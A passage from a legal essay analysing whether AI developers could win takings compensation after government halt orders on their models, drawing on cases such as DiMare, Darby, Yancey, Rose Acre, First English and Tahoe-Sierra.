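The mistaken tomato warnings of 2008 led to a takings case as well as Seaside Farm's tort suit. By the start of June there were 57 reported illnesses, and the FDA announced that the outbreak "appears to be linked" to three kinds of raw red tomato. According to Justia's *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015), a group of producers said that demand fell so far that their perishable crop lost all or almost all of its value. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim. *Seeing Red* (2016) reports that the judges were "not unsympathetic" but wanted to leave officials the "greatest leeway" to protect public health. The judges also stressed that the FDA, which had not banned any tomato sales, had only given out information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2016.

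A binding halt order forbids something, so it passes this test. But a regulator could do nearly as much damage by announcing that a model gives out instructions for nerve agents, and after *DiMare* the government would owe nothing for the customers the developer lost. This gives an official worried about compensation a reason to start with a warning, and a developer that wants to keep its claim a reason to ask for a written order.

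If Dario Amodei had agreed to withdraw Fable when officials, by their account, asked him to, Anthropic would have had almost no takings claim, because complying with a request, like heeding a warning, is voluntary. The letter that followed was a command, but it covered only foreigners. To claim compensation for cutting off its American customers, the company would have to prove that it had no practical way to comply without a full shutdown, so its lack of a real-time nationality check would matter a great deal.

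The cases are harder when the government puts pressure on a third party. A regulator might, for example, press the cloud company that hosts a model instead of the model's developer. In *A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers lost their franchises when the government required General Motors and Chrysler to cut dealerships as a condition of rescue loans. The Federal Circuit let the dealers pursue their claim, reasoning that pressure on a third party can amount to a taking if it is coercive rather than merely persuasive. Owners still dispute that standard. Fed Circuit Blog's *Dinh v. United States* quotes a petition that called the current test "a prohibitively onerous burden" and asked the Supreme Court whether owners must prove coercion at all.

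### A mistake is not a taking

Even after showing ownership and compulsion, a developer may not win by proving that the order was wrong. In the Federal Circuit's *Tabb Lakes, Ltd. v. United States* (1993), the owner lost on facts about as favorable to that argument as possible.

Tabb Lakes was building houses on 167 acres in Virginia when a scientist from the Army Corps of Engineers inspected the site for wetlands. On October 8, 1986, the Corps ordered the company to stop filling the wetlands until it had a permit. After ten months of negotiation, the company sued. The courts held that the Corps had no jurisdiction, because it had based its power over these wetlands on a memorandum about migratory birds that it adopted without the public comment the APA requires. The last appeal ended in December 1989, more than three years after the order, and the company then asked for compensation for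 those years.

Chief Judge Nies agreed that the government must pay for a taking that lasts even a day, but held that this order was not a taking. The company could still have built on the wetlands if it got a permit, and demanding a permit is not a taking, even though the Corps should not have required one. Such a mistake, the court held, "may give rise to a due process claim, not a taking claim", and the Due Process Clause does not entitle anyone to money. The company's finances did not help its claim either. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tabb Lakes, Inc. v. United States* (1993) notes that it kept earning substantial profits from the development while the order was in force.

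*Tabb Lakes* would be a serious obstacle for Anthropic, since Lutnick's letter was also formally a demand for a license. The developer in the running example is better placed if the halt statute offers no permit, because Nies distinguished the Corps' order from the flat ban on building in *First English* (1987), the leading case on temporary takings.

In *Lingle v. Chevron U.S.A. Inc.* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not a taking merely because it fails to achieve its purpose. Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their service stations, hoping to hold down gasoline prices. Chevron argued that the cap was a taking because it would not work, and the trial judge found its economist more persuasive than the state's. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Chevron's argument because whether a regulation works does not show how heavily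 it burdens the owner. A court deciding a takings claim assumes that the government acted for a valid public purpose. If it did not, the court should strike down the regulation even if the government pays compensation.

A developer that proves the test software scored refusals as successes is in Chevron's position. It has shown that the halt protected nobody, but the court must still determine how much the halt took from the developer.

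### When the order was illegal

Courts also refuse to hold the government liable for spending that Congress never authorized. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented every part of a building except the basement and then used the basement too, but the owners could not recover anything extra because Congress had capped the rent. This is a problem for a wrongly halted developer, because the stronger its proof that the order was illegal, the more easily the government can deny having authorized it. Tabb Lakes conceded, when the judges asked, that its claim depended on the order being valid.

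*Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) made it easier to bring a takings claim over an official's legal error. The company held federal leases to drill for oil and gas on an Indian reservation. Officials refused it permits because they read a statute as requiring the tribe's consent. According to Leagle, a case-law database, the company sued for $17 million. The Federal Circuit held that the claim could go ahead whether or not the officials had misread the statute, because interpreting such statutes was their job and they had done it in good faith.

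The most important case for emergency orders arose from the pandemic. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a "Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions" for tenants who could not pay their rent. In August 2021 the Supreme Court said that challengers were "virtually certain" to show that the CDC had exceeded its powers. By then landlords were suing for compensation, and the government, after months of defending the order as lawful, argued that it owed them nothing because the order had been unlawful.

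The Federal Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Prost held that an illegal act can still be authorized if officials performed it within the normal scope of their duties, for instance in a good-faith attempt to carry out a statute, and Congress had not expressly forbidden it. Stopping disease from spreading between states is the CDC's job, and Congress had extended the order by a month. Prost wrote that under the government's theory, officials could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months and then refuse to pay because they had no right to be there.

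Judge Dyk replied in dissent that the Supreme Court had never made the government pay when officials exceeded the power granted by the statute they acted under. In his view, the proper remedy was to ask a court to cancel the order, which these landlords had not done.

Under *Darby*, an unreasonable order would count as authorized because the official had the power to make it, and so would most excessive orders. Prost relied on an 1888 case in which the Secretary of War went beyond the surveyed area when taking land for a dam, and the government had to pay for the extra land too. For unlawful orders, the outcome would depend heavily on how Congress had worded the halt statute. If only the head of the agency may order a halt and a deputy signs instead, the developer probably has no takings claim, because in 1920 the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the period when an army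 general held land that only the Secretary of War could take.

The missing written finding in the running example is a harder case. If the statute merely tells the regulator to make a finding, omitting it looks like an ordinary legal error of the kind in *Del-Rio*, but if the statute forbids any halt without one, the order breaks an express prohibition. In 1977 the Federal Circuit's predecessor denied an Indian community compensation for a right-of-way across its land because the officials who granted it had not obtained the consents required by statute.

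Even a mistake of fact can put an official's authority in doubt. Dyk cited *Florida Rock Industries v. United States* (1986), in which Army engineers had refused a permit to mine limestone because they expected the mining to pollute federal waters. The trial judge found that it would not. The Federal Circuit rejected that finding, but said that if it had been right, the Army would have had no power to act and there could be no taking. By this reasoning, under a statute that covers only models that "pose an imminent danger", a developer that proved its model safe would lose its takings claim. *Darby* points the other way, because an official who honestly believes there is a danger is doing the job, and Dyk too accepted that officials can misread the facts without losing their authority. Congress could avoid the dispute by giving the regulator power over models that it reasonably finds dangerous.

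Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's reasons for labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk looked like a pretext. That finding helped Anthropic get the label set aside, but it would count against the company in a takings suit under the good-faith test, because an official who acts on a pretext is not carrying out a statute in good faith.

### *Darby* since 2024

The government asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on June 6 in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), with three of the ten judges dissenting. Judge Chen agreed with Prost but called both readings of "authorized" reasonable and urged the Supreme Court to choose between them. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reports that the Justice Department obtained extra time to appeal there but let the final deadline, November 3, 2025, pass.

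The case went back to the Court of Federal Claims, and the two sides are negotiating a settlement. Multifamily Dive counts 2,633 claims in the landlords' complaint, filed at the end of August 2026. The landlords once sought $26 billion, and one of their lawyers now expects about $1 billion. The issues in dispute include how long the halt effectively lasted, because courts were so backed up when it ended that landlords could not get eviction hearings for months. *Darby* binds the Court of Federal Claims, but the Supreme Court could still reject it in another case.

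Only half of the decision helps a halted developer. Prost also held that the moratorium was a physical taking, which requires payment without weighing costs and benefits, because it forced landlords to keep housing people they had a right to remove. This point is contested even for landlords. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that a Seattle judge dismissed a similar claim over state and city eviction bans, reasoning that rules for landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings. A halt order puts nobody on the developer's property, so the developer would have to use the looser test of *Penn Central* (1978), under which owners usually lose.

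### Between tort and takings

The government's error neither creates a takings claim nor defeats one. In the running example, the developer's best fact is that its model was safe all along, but that does not help it establish property, compulsion or lawful authority. A second developer, whose equally long and costly halt prevented a real attack, would have just as good an argument on all three. The model's safety does not help the first developer in tort either, because the official was careful.

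Growers hurt by the 2008 tomato warnings lost both takings and tort claims. Food Safety News' *Another tomato grower loses claim regarding 2008 outbreak* (2016) reported Seaside's defeat in tort just over a year after DiMare and its fellow producers lost their takings case.

Dyk thinks the gap should stay. The discretionary function exception would have barred a tort suit over the eviction moratorium, and Dyk objected that *Darby* let the landlords recover through a takings claim what Congress had refused to let them recover in tort. Prost answered that without a takings claim the landlords would have had no meaningful remedy. For AI halts, Prost has the stronger argument. Dyk relies on the owner's ability to get an illegal order cancelled, but that took the landlords almost a year, and a 45-day halt would be over long before then.

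## When danger excuses the government from paying

A developer that has proved property, compulsion and lawful authority can still lose, because the government may answer that it owes nothing for stopping something dangerous. This defense has three versions. Under the police power, a government can forbid harmful uses of property. Under the necessity doctrine, it can destroy property to stop a fire or an invading army. Nuisance law has long barred people from using their property in ways that injure others, so the government can also argue that the owner never had a right to the use it stopped.

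Lawyers often conflate the doctrines that excuse the government from paying because of danger. The doctrines differ on whether the danger had to be real or officials only needed good reason to believe in it, and this difference matters most to the owner of a safe model.

### Forbidding a harmful use

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas when beer was legal there. By the time the state banned the trade, the building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 as anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a ban on a use that the legislature has validly found harmful to health, morals or safety does not take property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia went further. The state entomologist ordered Miller to cut down a stand of ornamental red cedars because they can carry a fungus that ruins nearby apple orchards. Miller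 got $100 toward the cost of the work and nothing for the trees. The Court reasoned that Virginia had to allow harm to either the cedars or the apple trees, and could save the more valuable.

Neither case involved a mistake. The Court deferred to the legislature's view of alcohol in general and required no proof that Mugler's own beer had hurt anyone, which suggests that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough to excuse the government from paying. But the order to Miller depended on a finding about particular trees, and he could contest it in court before he cut them down, which a developer under an emergency halt order cannot do.

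Some old cases about particular property, however, made officials liable for their mistakes. In *Miller v. Horton* (1891), a Massachusetts board of health had killed a horse for having glanders, a contagious disease, and a judge later found that the horse was healthy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then on the state's highest court, held the board members personally liable even if they had honestly believed the horse was sick, because the statute let them kill only diseased horses. The Supreme Court was just as strict in *North American Cold Storage*, the 1908 case about putrid food. If the owner sued afterwards, the inspectors had to prove to a jury that the food had been bad. Officials now have immunities that would defeat most such suits, so developers can use these cases only as an argument about fairness. That argument is decent because the 1908 ruling also lets officials act without a hearing.

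### Destroying property in an emergency

During the great Boston fire of 1872, firefighters destroyed a building to stop the flames from spreading. The Supreme Court refused the owner compensation in *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879) because the common law let anyone destroy property when there was "actual necessity" to stop a fire. *Bowditch* was a ruling on Massachusetts law, but the Court built on it in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila at the end of 1941, the US Army blew up the oil companies' terminals there. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and the Court held that it did not have to pay for them. Two justices dissented, arguing that the public should bear the loss when the war effort requires one owner's property.

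The danger was real in both the Boston and Manila cases. Boston was on fire, and the Japanese army entered Manila within days. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), a company sued after the Forest Service burned its timber to fight a wildfire. The Federal Circuit let the claim go ahead because the government had to show both an actual emergency and an actual need to burn that land. The wildfire was real, so the court did not have to decide whether the government must pay when officials are honestly wrong about the emergency.

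The Supreme Court came closest to addressing mistaken danger in *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), about a trader whose goods an army officer had seized during the Mexican War. Chief Justice Taney wrote that an officer with reasonable grounds to fear an immediate danger is not a trespasser, even if the fear later proves false, but that the government must then pay the owner. The majority in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) dismissed this as a passing remark about property the army had wanted to use, so it is weak support for a developer seeking compensation today.

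Most halt orders would leave the weights intact, so the necessity cases fit them poorly. The necessity doctrine would matter if a regulator ordered a developer to delete its weights. If the model later proved safe, *TrinCo* would give the developer a good argument that there had been no actual emergency.

### Uses the owner never had a right to

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986. Two years later the state barred him from building houses on them, and a trial judge found that the ban made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that destroys all the economic value of land is a taking, even if the legislature describes it as preventing harm, because a competent drafter can describe almost any regulation that way. The state could avoid paying only by showing that its property or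 nuisance law already prohibited the houses. Its courts found no such rule, and the state bought the lots.

This defense applies only when the danger is real. A judge in a nuisance case looks at what the use of the property does, or will probably do, to other people, and an official's sincere alarm is not enough. A model that gives strangers working instructions for a nerve agent might well be a nuisance. The model in the running example was harmless, so the government could not use this defense against its owner.

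Developers mostly can't rely on *Lucas*. The ruling concerned a total loss of value, and in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court refused to treat a temporary ban on building as one. In *Lucas*, the Court also warned that owners of goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless. Courts therefore decide most claims under the *Penn Central* test, weighing the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Under this test, the government does not have to prove a nuisance, and its safety purpose counts in its favor as part of the third factor.

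### Healthy turkeys and suspect eggs

Two Federal Circuit cases about poultry, decided 19 years apart, give the best evidence of how that weighing works in a health emergency.

In November 1983, Andrew and Elizabeth Yancey bought 3,000 turkey hens and 295 toms for their farm in Virginia, planning to sell hatching eggs to customers in other states. A lethal bird flu had just broken out in Pennsylvania. After milder cases appeared in Virginia, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) feared these might turn lethal and barred their county's poultry and eggs from crossing state lines. The Yanceys read about the quarantine in a newspaper the day before it took effect. Their own flock tested clean. Feeding and housing it cost up to $1,800 a week, and they could not find a buyer in Virginia for breeding birds or eggs, so in February 1984 they sold the flock for meat. They got $20,887 for birds worth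 $91,616, a loss of 77%.

The USDA paid owners for birds they had to destroy because of infection or exposure, but it denied the Yanceys' claim for $63,556 because their turkeys were healthy. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit judges thought this gave farmers a perverse reason to let their flocks catch the disease. They found no right to payment in the statute, but held that the USDA's quarantine was a taking under the Constitution. The Yanceys did not have to show that the USDA was wrong to impose it. Their loss was severe, they could not have foreseen it, and the birds had no other worthwhile use. The judges reasoned that if the quarantine was meant to benefit the public, the public should bear the loss, not a couple whose turkeys were not diseased. They also cited a 1988 Florida ruling that required the state to pay for healthy citrus trees it had destroyed to control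 a plant disease.

In *Empire Kosher Poultry v. Hallowell* (1987), another federal appeals court had already ruled against a Pennsylvania chicken company affected by the same outbreak. The Federal Circuit treated that case as different because the company could still sell its chickens for meat inside the quarantine area, as it had intended.

Rose Acre Farms, an Indiana egg producer, lost its case for compensation after 16 years. In 1990 the USDA put emergency rules into force, without waiting for public comment, against a type of salmonella that hens can pass into their eggs. That fall, investigators traced three outbreaks to three of Rose Acre's farms. More than 400 people fell ill, according to *Uneasy over eggs* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which supported the government in the case. For 25 months the company could not sell eggs in their shells from the affected henhouses.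 It had to sell them to plants that pasteurize eggs for products such as cake mix, and those plants paid about six cents a dozen less.

The trial judge twice ruled for Rose Acre, the second time awarding about $5.4 million before interest and fees. He relied on a 219% fall in the company's profits on the three farms. In *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), the Federal Circuit reversed that award, largely because a percentage fall in profit can make a small loss look enormous. A company that makes something for $3.00 and sells it for $3.02 loses all its profit if the price drops by two cents. The Federal Circuit looked instead at how much value the eggs had lost. About 43% of the three farms' eggs went to pasteurizing plants, and those eggs lost around 10% of their value.

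Rose Acre won on expectations, because government scientists had believed until recently that salmonella could enter an egg only through a crack in the shell. But the Federal Circuit held that the character of the rules strongly favored the government. The rules applied to almost every egg producer, and infected eggs could have caused serious illness and possibly death. The court distinguished *Yancey* partly because bird flu had posed little risk to humans, and concluded that owners generally go unpaid when their loss is "slight and temporary" and the potential for physical harm to the public is significant.

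Rose Acre's best argument was close to the one a wrongly halted developer would make. The USDA restricted a flock if bacteria turned up in manure or on egg-moving machinery, then classed the whole henhouse as infected if one hen's organs tested positive. The trial judge thought these methods ineffective and said the agency could have tested the eggs. In a 2004 appeal, the Federal Circuit answered that the company had not shown the rules to be inconsistent with what the government knew at the time. In 2009, after *Lingle*, the court refused to consider whether the rules worked. Under either approach, later proof that a test was bad does not turn a restriction into a taking.

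The 2009 judges relied on the size of the loss and the threat to people. The word "potential" suggests that they meant the threat as it looked when the officials acted. They did not state a rule that owners of healthy property get paid and owners of infected property don't, though the two cases are easy to misread that way.

### Goods held as evidence

The government has a much stronger defense if it physically seizes property to enforce the criminal law. In August 2000, AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler, delivered $150,826 worth of Viagra and other medicines to a West Virginia pharmacy whose owners had been charged with federal crimes a few days earlier. Prosecutors seized the drugs. The pharmacy had not paid for them, so AmeriSource still owned them. It asked for them back before they expired and suggested that the government keep a sample. Prosecutors replied that they needed all of them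 for trial. They never introduced any in evidence, and by the time the case ended the drugs had expired and were worthless.

In *AmeriSource Corporation v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to a wholesaler whose drugs the government had seized in a criminal case. The court held that goods seized under the police power are not taken for "public use", so the Takings Clause does not apply. The wholesaler's innocence and the legality of its drugs made no difference, as long as the drugs had some tenable connection to the crime. An owner who objects has to ask the trial court to return the property, as AmeriSource had done. The judges admitted that the result was unfair and suggested that Congress might one day pass a law to pay such owners.

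Prosecutors who seized a developer's servers as evidence against one of its customers could therefore keep them until the model was obsolete and owe nothing. This is odd given *Horne*, where physically taking raisins put the government in a weaker legal position than limiting their sale would have. A regulator who wanted to avoid paying compensation would have some reason to work with prosecutors.

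### Innocent owners and the police

Other courts are now split over whether the police power excuses the government so completely. Most of the recent cases concern houses and shops that police wrecked while chasing someone other than the owner.

Justice Sotomayor (2024) described a Texas case, *Baker v. City of McKinney*. In July 2020 an armed fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house. He let the girl go but told the police he would not be taken alive. Officers fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and drove a tank-like vehicle through the fence, then found that he had killed himself. The damage came to about $50,000, and Baker's insurer refused to cover it. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000 against the city. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed. It rejected the city's claim that the Takings Clause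 never applies to the police power, but held that a city owes nothing for damage that was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the case raised a serious question. If the city had razed the house to build a park, it would have had to pay, and protecting the neighbors from a gunman is also a public benefit. She also distinguished the fire and wartime cases, in which the property was going to be lost anyway, from Baker's, in which the destruction was necessary but not inevitable.

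That distinction would help developers, because a safe model was not about to be lost anyway. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), a property-rights group that filed a brief for Baker, called the necessity exception narrow. The cases it listed involved a fire and two wartime demolitions.

Lower courts have since ruled against owners. In Los Angeles, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into Carlos Pena's print shop during a 13-hour standoff with an armed fugitive, causing about $60,000 in damage. The Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for the city in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). According to Bond Case Briefs' *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the judges compared the fugitive to a hostile force that had seized the shop, which obliged the city to act. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Carves Out Necessity Exception* describes the new rule as covering damage from a lawful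 and reasonable use of the police power. That sounds more like a test of reasonable belief than of actual necessity.

Amy Hadley's case comes closest to a mistaken halt order, because the police were wrong about the danger. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that officers in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly concluded that a fugitive had used the internet connection at her home. In June 2022 they fired 30 tear gas canisters into the house, smashed windows and punched holes in the walls. The fugitive had never been there. Hadley estimated the damage at $16,000 or more, and insurance covered only part of it. The Seventh Circuit holds that the Takings Clause does not cover property destroyed under the police power, so it did not need to decide whether the raid was necessary.

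Hadley would have had a better chance of compensation under the Fifth Circuit's test if "objectively" necessary means necessary given what was actually true. The courts didn't settle that question in Baker's case or Pena's, because the fugitive was inside in both.

The Supreme Court could have settled the question this fall, but on October 19 it declined to hear either *Hadley* or *Pena* (*Order List*, 2026). Sotomayor and Gorsuch again wrote separately. As Reason quotes them, it is still an "open question" whether any of the lower courts' approaches fits the Court's precedents, and few of those courts have explained where a police-power exception comes from. They thought the lower courts should consider the issue further.

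### A safe model, halted

A developer suing the federal government would be in the Federal Circuit, which Sotomayor grouped with the Seventh Circuit because of *AmeriSource*. The government would surely cite that case to argue that it owes nothing because a halt order is an exercise of the police power. That argument would probably fail, because one Federal Circuit panel cannot overrule an earlier one, and *Yancey* had already held that a proper regulation can be a taking. A year after *AmeriSource*, *Rose Acre* applied the ordinary *Penn Central* test to a food safety rule and left open whether the government may seize food without liability just by declaring it dangerous. *AmeriSource* makes more sense as a rule about evidence and contraband.

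The danger would therefore weaken the developer's case without ending it. In the basic version of the running example, the developer would cite *Yancey*, which also involved a safe product, a careful regulator and a sudden loss. The government would answer that it halted the model to save lives, while the bird flu in *Yancey* hardly threatened people. The developer could reply that the model never threatened anyone, but this works only if judges assess the danger in hindsight, and *Rose Acre* suggests that they don't. For a halt order that was reasonable but wrong, the third *Penn Central* factor would probably favor the government.

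The developer has two advantages over Rose Acre. First, nobody was hurt in the running example, whereas hundreds of people had fallen ill from eggs that investigators traced to Rose Acre's farms. Second, a halt order usually names one company, while the salmonella rules covered a whole industry. Judges consider whether a burden falls on a few owners, but Rose Acre's complaint that it bore more than its share failed because the rules applied to any farm with a positive test.

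The other kinds of mistake change the result less than one would expect. If the official ignored the engineer's warning, the order was unreasonable, but after *Lingle* a bad reason is mainly a due process problem. If the order was excessive, the developer faces the problem that the Federal Circuit dismissed Rose Acre's argument about a less burdensome test. The developer's strongest claim is for days 11 to 45, after the laboratory has found its error. By then the government knows of no danger, so it can hardly justify the halt as protecting the public. Even for this period, losses from delay may be left out, as they were in *Rose Acre*. Some of the company's cleaned henhouses stood empty for long periods while it waited for an inspection that consisted of looking around with a flashlight, but the appeal judges did not count those losses because the claim was only about the eggs.

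There is a case for changing the rule so that the government pays whenever the danger turns out not to have been real, as Holmes's court made the board of health pay for the horse. The public benefits from the caution, and this rule would make it bear the cost. But the rule would be much harder to apply to AI than to livestock. A laboratory can test a turkey for flu, but nobody has a comparable test to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and Anthropic and Commerce still disagree about Fable months after the controls ended. The outcome would therefore often depend on who had the burden of proof. Few developers would be paid if they had to prove their models safe, while the government might end up paying for some dangerous models if it had to prove the danger.

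Under current law, a developer whose model was safe has to win compensation mainly on the size of its loss. The Yanceys were compensated after losing 77% of the value of their flock, but Rose Acre, which lost about 10% of the value of the diverted eggs, was not. A 45-day halt could resemble either case, because it cuts off all of the model's income while it lasts but only a small part of what the model will earn over its life.

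## Temporary takings: First English and what followed

When the regulator in the running example lifts the halt after 45 days, the developer gets its model back, and the government could argue that there is nothing left to pay for. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *First English* (1987), a case about a church campground. But the Court decided only what a government owes once a taking has happened. It did not decide whether a short ban is a taking, and owners have usually lost on that question.

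### The campground

In 1957 the First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale bought 21 acres in a canyon in the Angeles National Forest and ran a camp there called Lutherglen, partly for disabled children. In July 1977 a fire burned about 3,860 acres of the hills upstream, leaving little vegetation to slow runoff. The following February a storm dropped 11 inches of rain in two days. The flood killed ten people and swept away Lutherglen's buildings. Nobody died on the church's land because it had postponed a children's camp planned for that week.

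In January 1979 Los Angeles County barred anyone from building or rebuilding in the flood area while it studied permanent rules. The ban took effect at once because the county thought public safety required it. The church sued about a month later, claiming it had lost all use of Lutherglen and seeking damages.

California's courts would not hear that claim. Under a state precedent from the same year, *Agins v. Tiburon*, the government had to pay an owner only if it kept a regulation in force after a court found that the regulation went too far. If it repealed the regulation, it owed nothing for the years the regulation had been in effect. The trial judge struck out the church's allegation as irrelevant without asking whether it was true.

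The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that once a regulation has taken all use of an owner's land, nothing the government does later cancels its duty to pay for the time the taking lasted. The government can still amend the regulation, withdraw it or buy the property, but withdrawing it only ends the period for which the government must pay.

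The justices assumed that the ban had denied the church all use of its land, because the California court had assumed so. They did not decide whether it had, or whether the power to make safety rules excused the county from paying. They also did not address "normal delays" in getting building permits and zoning changes.

After the case returned to the state courts, the California Court of Appeal ruled against the church in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1989) for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. First, the ban protected lives and left the church some use of its land. Campers could still pitch tents, cook and play games, and eight of the church's 21 acres were outside the ban. Second, even if the ban was too broad to be permanent, it was a reasonable temporary measure. The county finished its study in less than two years and passed a somewhat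 looser permanent ordinance within another nine months or so. Judge Johnson wrote that the county did not have to "cut any corners" for the church's sake.

A government lawyer defending a halt order would rely on this opinion, but parts of it fit AI poorly. Johnson noted that tents and games would have meant little to the owner of a factory or a coal mine, and a halted commercial model is more like the factory. Every owner along the creek also benefited from the ban on the neighbors' buildings, whereas a company halted on its own gets no comparable benefit. Johnson also relied partly on whether the ban substantially advanced public safety, a test the Supreme Court dropped in *Lingle*.

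The Texas Supreme Court recently gave a safety purpose less weight. After a hurricane, Houston required homes in its floodplain to stand at least two feet above the 500-year flood level, and a developer sued under the state constitution. Bond Case Briefs' *Commons of Lake Houston, Ltd. v. City of Houston* (2025) reports that the city could not defeat the claim just because it had used its police power, though the developer still had to prove a taking.

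### The three *Penn Central* factors

Courts decide most of these claims under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Penn Central owned Grand Central Terminal and had agreed to lease the space above it for an office tower of more than 50 stories, for at least $3 million a year once the tower was finished. New York's landmarks commission refused permission for the tower. The Supreme Court held that the city owed Penn Central nothing, and named three factors that matter most in such cases.

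The first is economic impact. A court compares the property's value with and without the restriction, and must consider "the parcel as a whole". Penn Central could not treat the air above its station as a separate property that the city had taken entirely, because it could still run the station at a profit and transfer some building rights to sites nearby.

The Federal Circuit applies the same idea to time. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), Congress had barred the owner of a low-income apartment complex from paying off its federally insured mortgage early for about five years. Paying it off would have let the owner charge market rents. The owner lost most of its return in those years, but only about 18% of the property's value over its whole life. The court used the 18% figure and found no taking, noting that it knew of no case in which a court had found one on a loss of less than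 half.

The second factor is how far the restriction upset the expectations the owner reasonably had when it invested. A developer that trained its model before Congress passed any halt statute could say that it had no warning, but one that invested afterwards could hardly say so. The government would argue that every developer has had some warning since June 2026. A developer could also win on this factor and still lose its case, as Rose Acre did.

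The third factor, the character of the government's action, is the vaguest. Courts have used it to ask whether officials physically invaded the property, whether they were protecting lives, and whether the burden fell on one owner or many. The first two questions would usually favor a regulator that halts a model, and the third would usually favor the developer.

The Supreme Court has never said how to add up the factors, so a judge has a good deal of freedom.

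### The Lake Tahoe moratorium

The main modern case on temporary bans concerns building lots around Lake Tahoe, where development was sending soil and nutrients into the lake and clouding its clear water. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984 while it wrote a new plan. Landowners sued, many of them individuals who had bought a lot to build a home on, often for retirement.

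In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for 32 months, so the agency should have to pay automatically, as South Carolina did in *Lucas*. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, six to three. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, said the owners were defining their property by the ban itself. If a court counts only the months when a ban was in force, the owner has always lost all use, and every permit delay becomes a total ban. He considered the owners' whole interest in the lots, which lasts indefinitely and regains its value "as soon as the prohibition is lifted".

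Stevens also worried that a rule requiring payment for any complete but temporary ban would apply when police close off a crime scene or inspectors shut a business for violating health codes. An AI halt order is quite close to the second example, though the Court was assuming that the business really had broken the rules.

The decision is narrower than governments sometimes suggest. The owners had given up any argument under *Penn Central*, so the justices did not hold that a 32-month ban can never be a taking. The trial judge had rejected a *Penn Central* claim partly because the average owner held a lot for 25 years before building on it, and 32 months is about 11% of that time.

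Several of Stevens's remarks would help a halted developer. He thought a region-wide ban was less likely to single out one owner for a special burden, which implies that an order naming one company deserves closer scrutiny. He allowed that judges might view any moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism". He also left open the arguments that a series of rolling bans can add up to a permanent one and that an agency may be stalling. The Tahoe owners could not use the first because the Court had declined to review it, and the trial judge's finding that the agency acted diligently and in good faith ruled out the second.

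Rehnquist, who had written *First English*, dissented in *Tahoe-Sierra*. By his count, later regulations and a court injunction had kept the owners from building for almost six years, while the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. He therefore thought it mattered very little whether a ban was labeled temporary or permanent. He also pointed out that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the lots for the same period, and he saw no practical difference for an owner who cannot use the land either way.

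### Repeated floods, and long waits

Rehnquist's worry about labels came up again when the government renewed a temporary measure year after year. The Army Corps of Engineers runs a dam upstream of a 23,000-acre wildlife area in Arkansas. In 1993 farmers asked the Corps to release water more slowly in the fall so they would have longer to harvest. The Corps agreed, and so had to keep releasing water into the next spring and summer, when the trees downstream were growing. Each year until 2000 it decided again to do the same, despite repeated objections from the state's game commission. The resulting floods weakened the trees' roots, a drought followed, and more than 18 million board feet of timber died or lost value.

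The trial judge awarded $5.7 million. The Federal Circuit reversed because the flooding was temporary, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012). Justice Ginsburg wrote that temporary floods are not automatically exempt from the Takings Clause, and that courts should consider how long the interference lasted, whether officials intended or could have foreseen it, the character of the land, the owner's reasonable expectations, and how severe the damage was. The Federal Circuit then upheld the award in 2013.

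Flooding physically invades land, so *Arkansas* doesn't translate directly to a halt order, but two points still apply. The yearly decisions counted together, and the government conceded that a long enough series of "nominally temporary but substantively identical" departures from its plan might be a taking. The commission's complaints also helped to show that the Corps could foresee the harm. A halted developer therefore has reason to put its losses in writing early and update the figures at each renewal.

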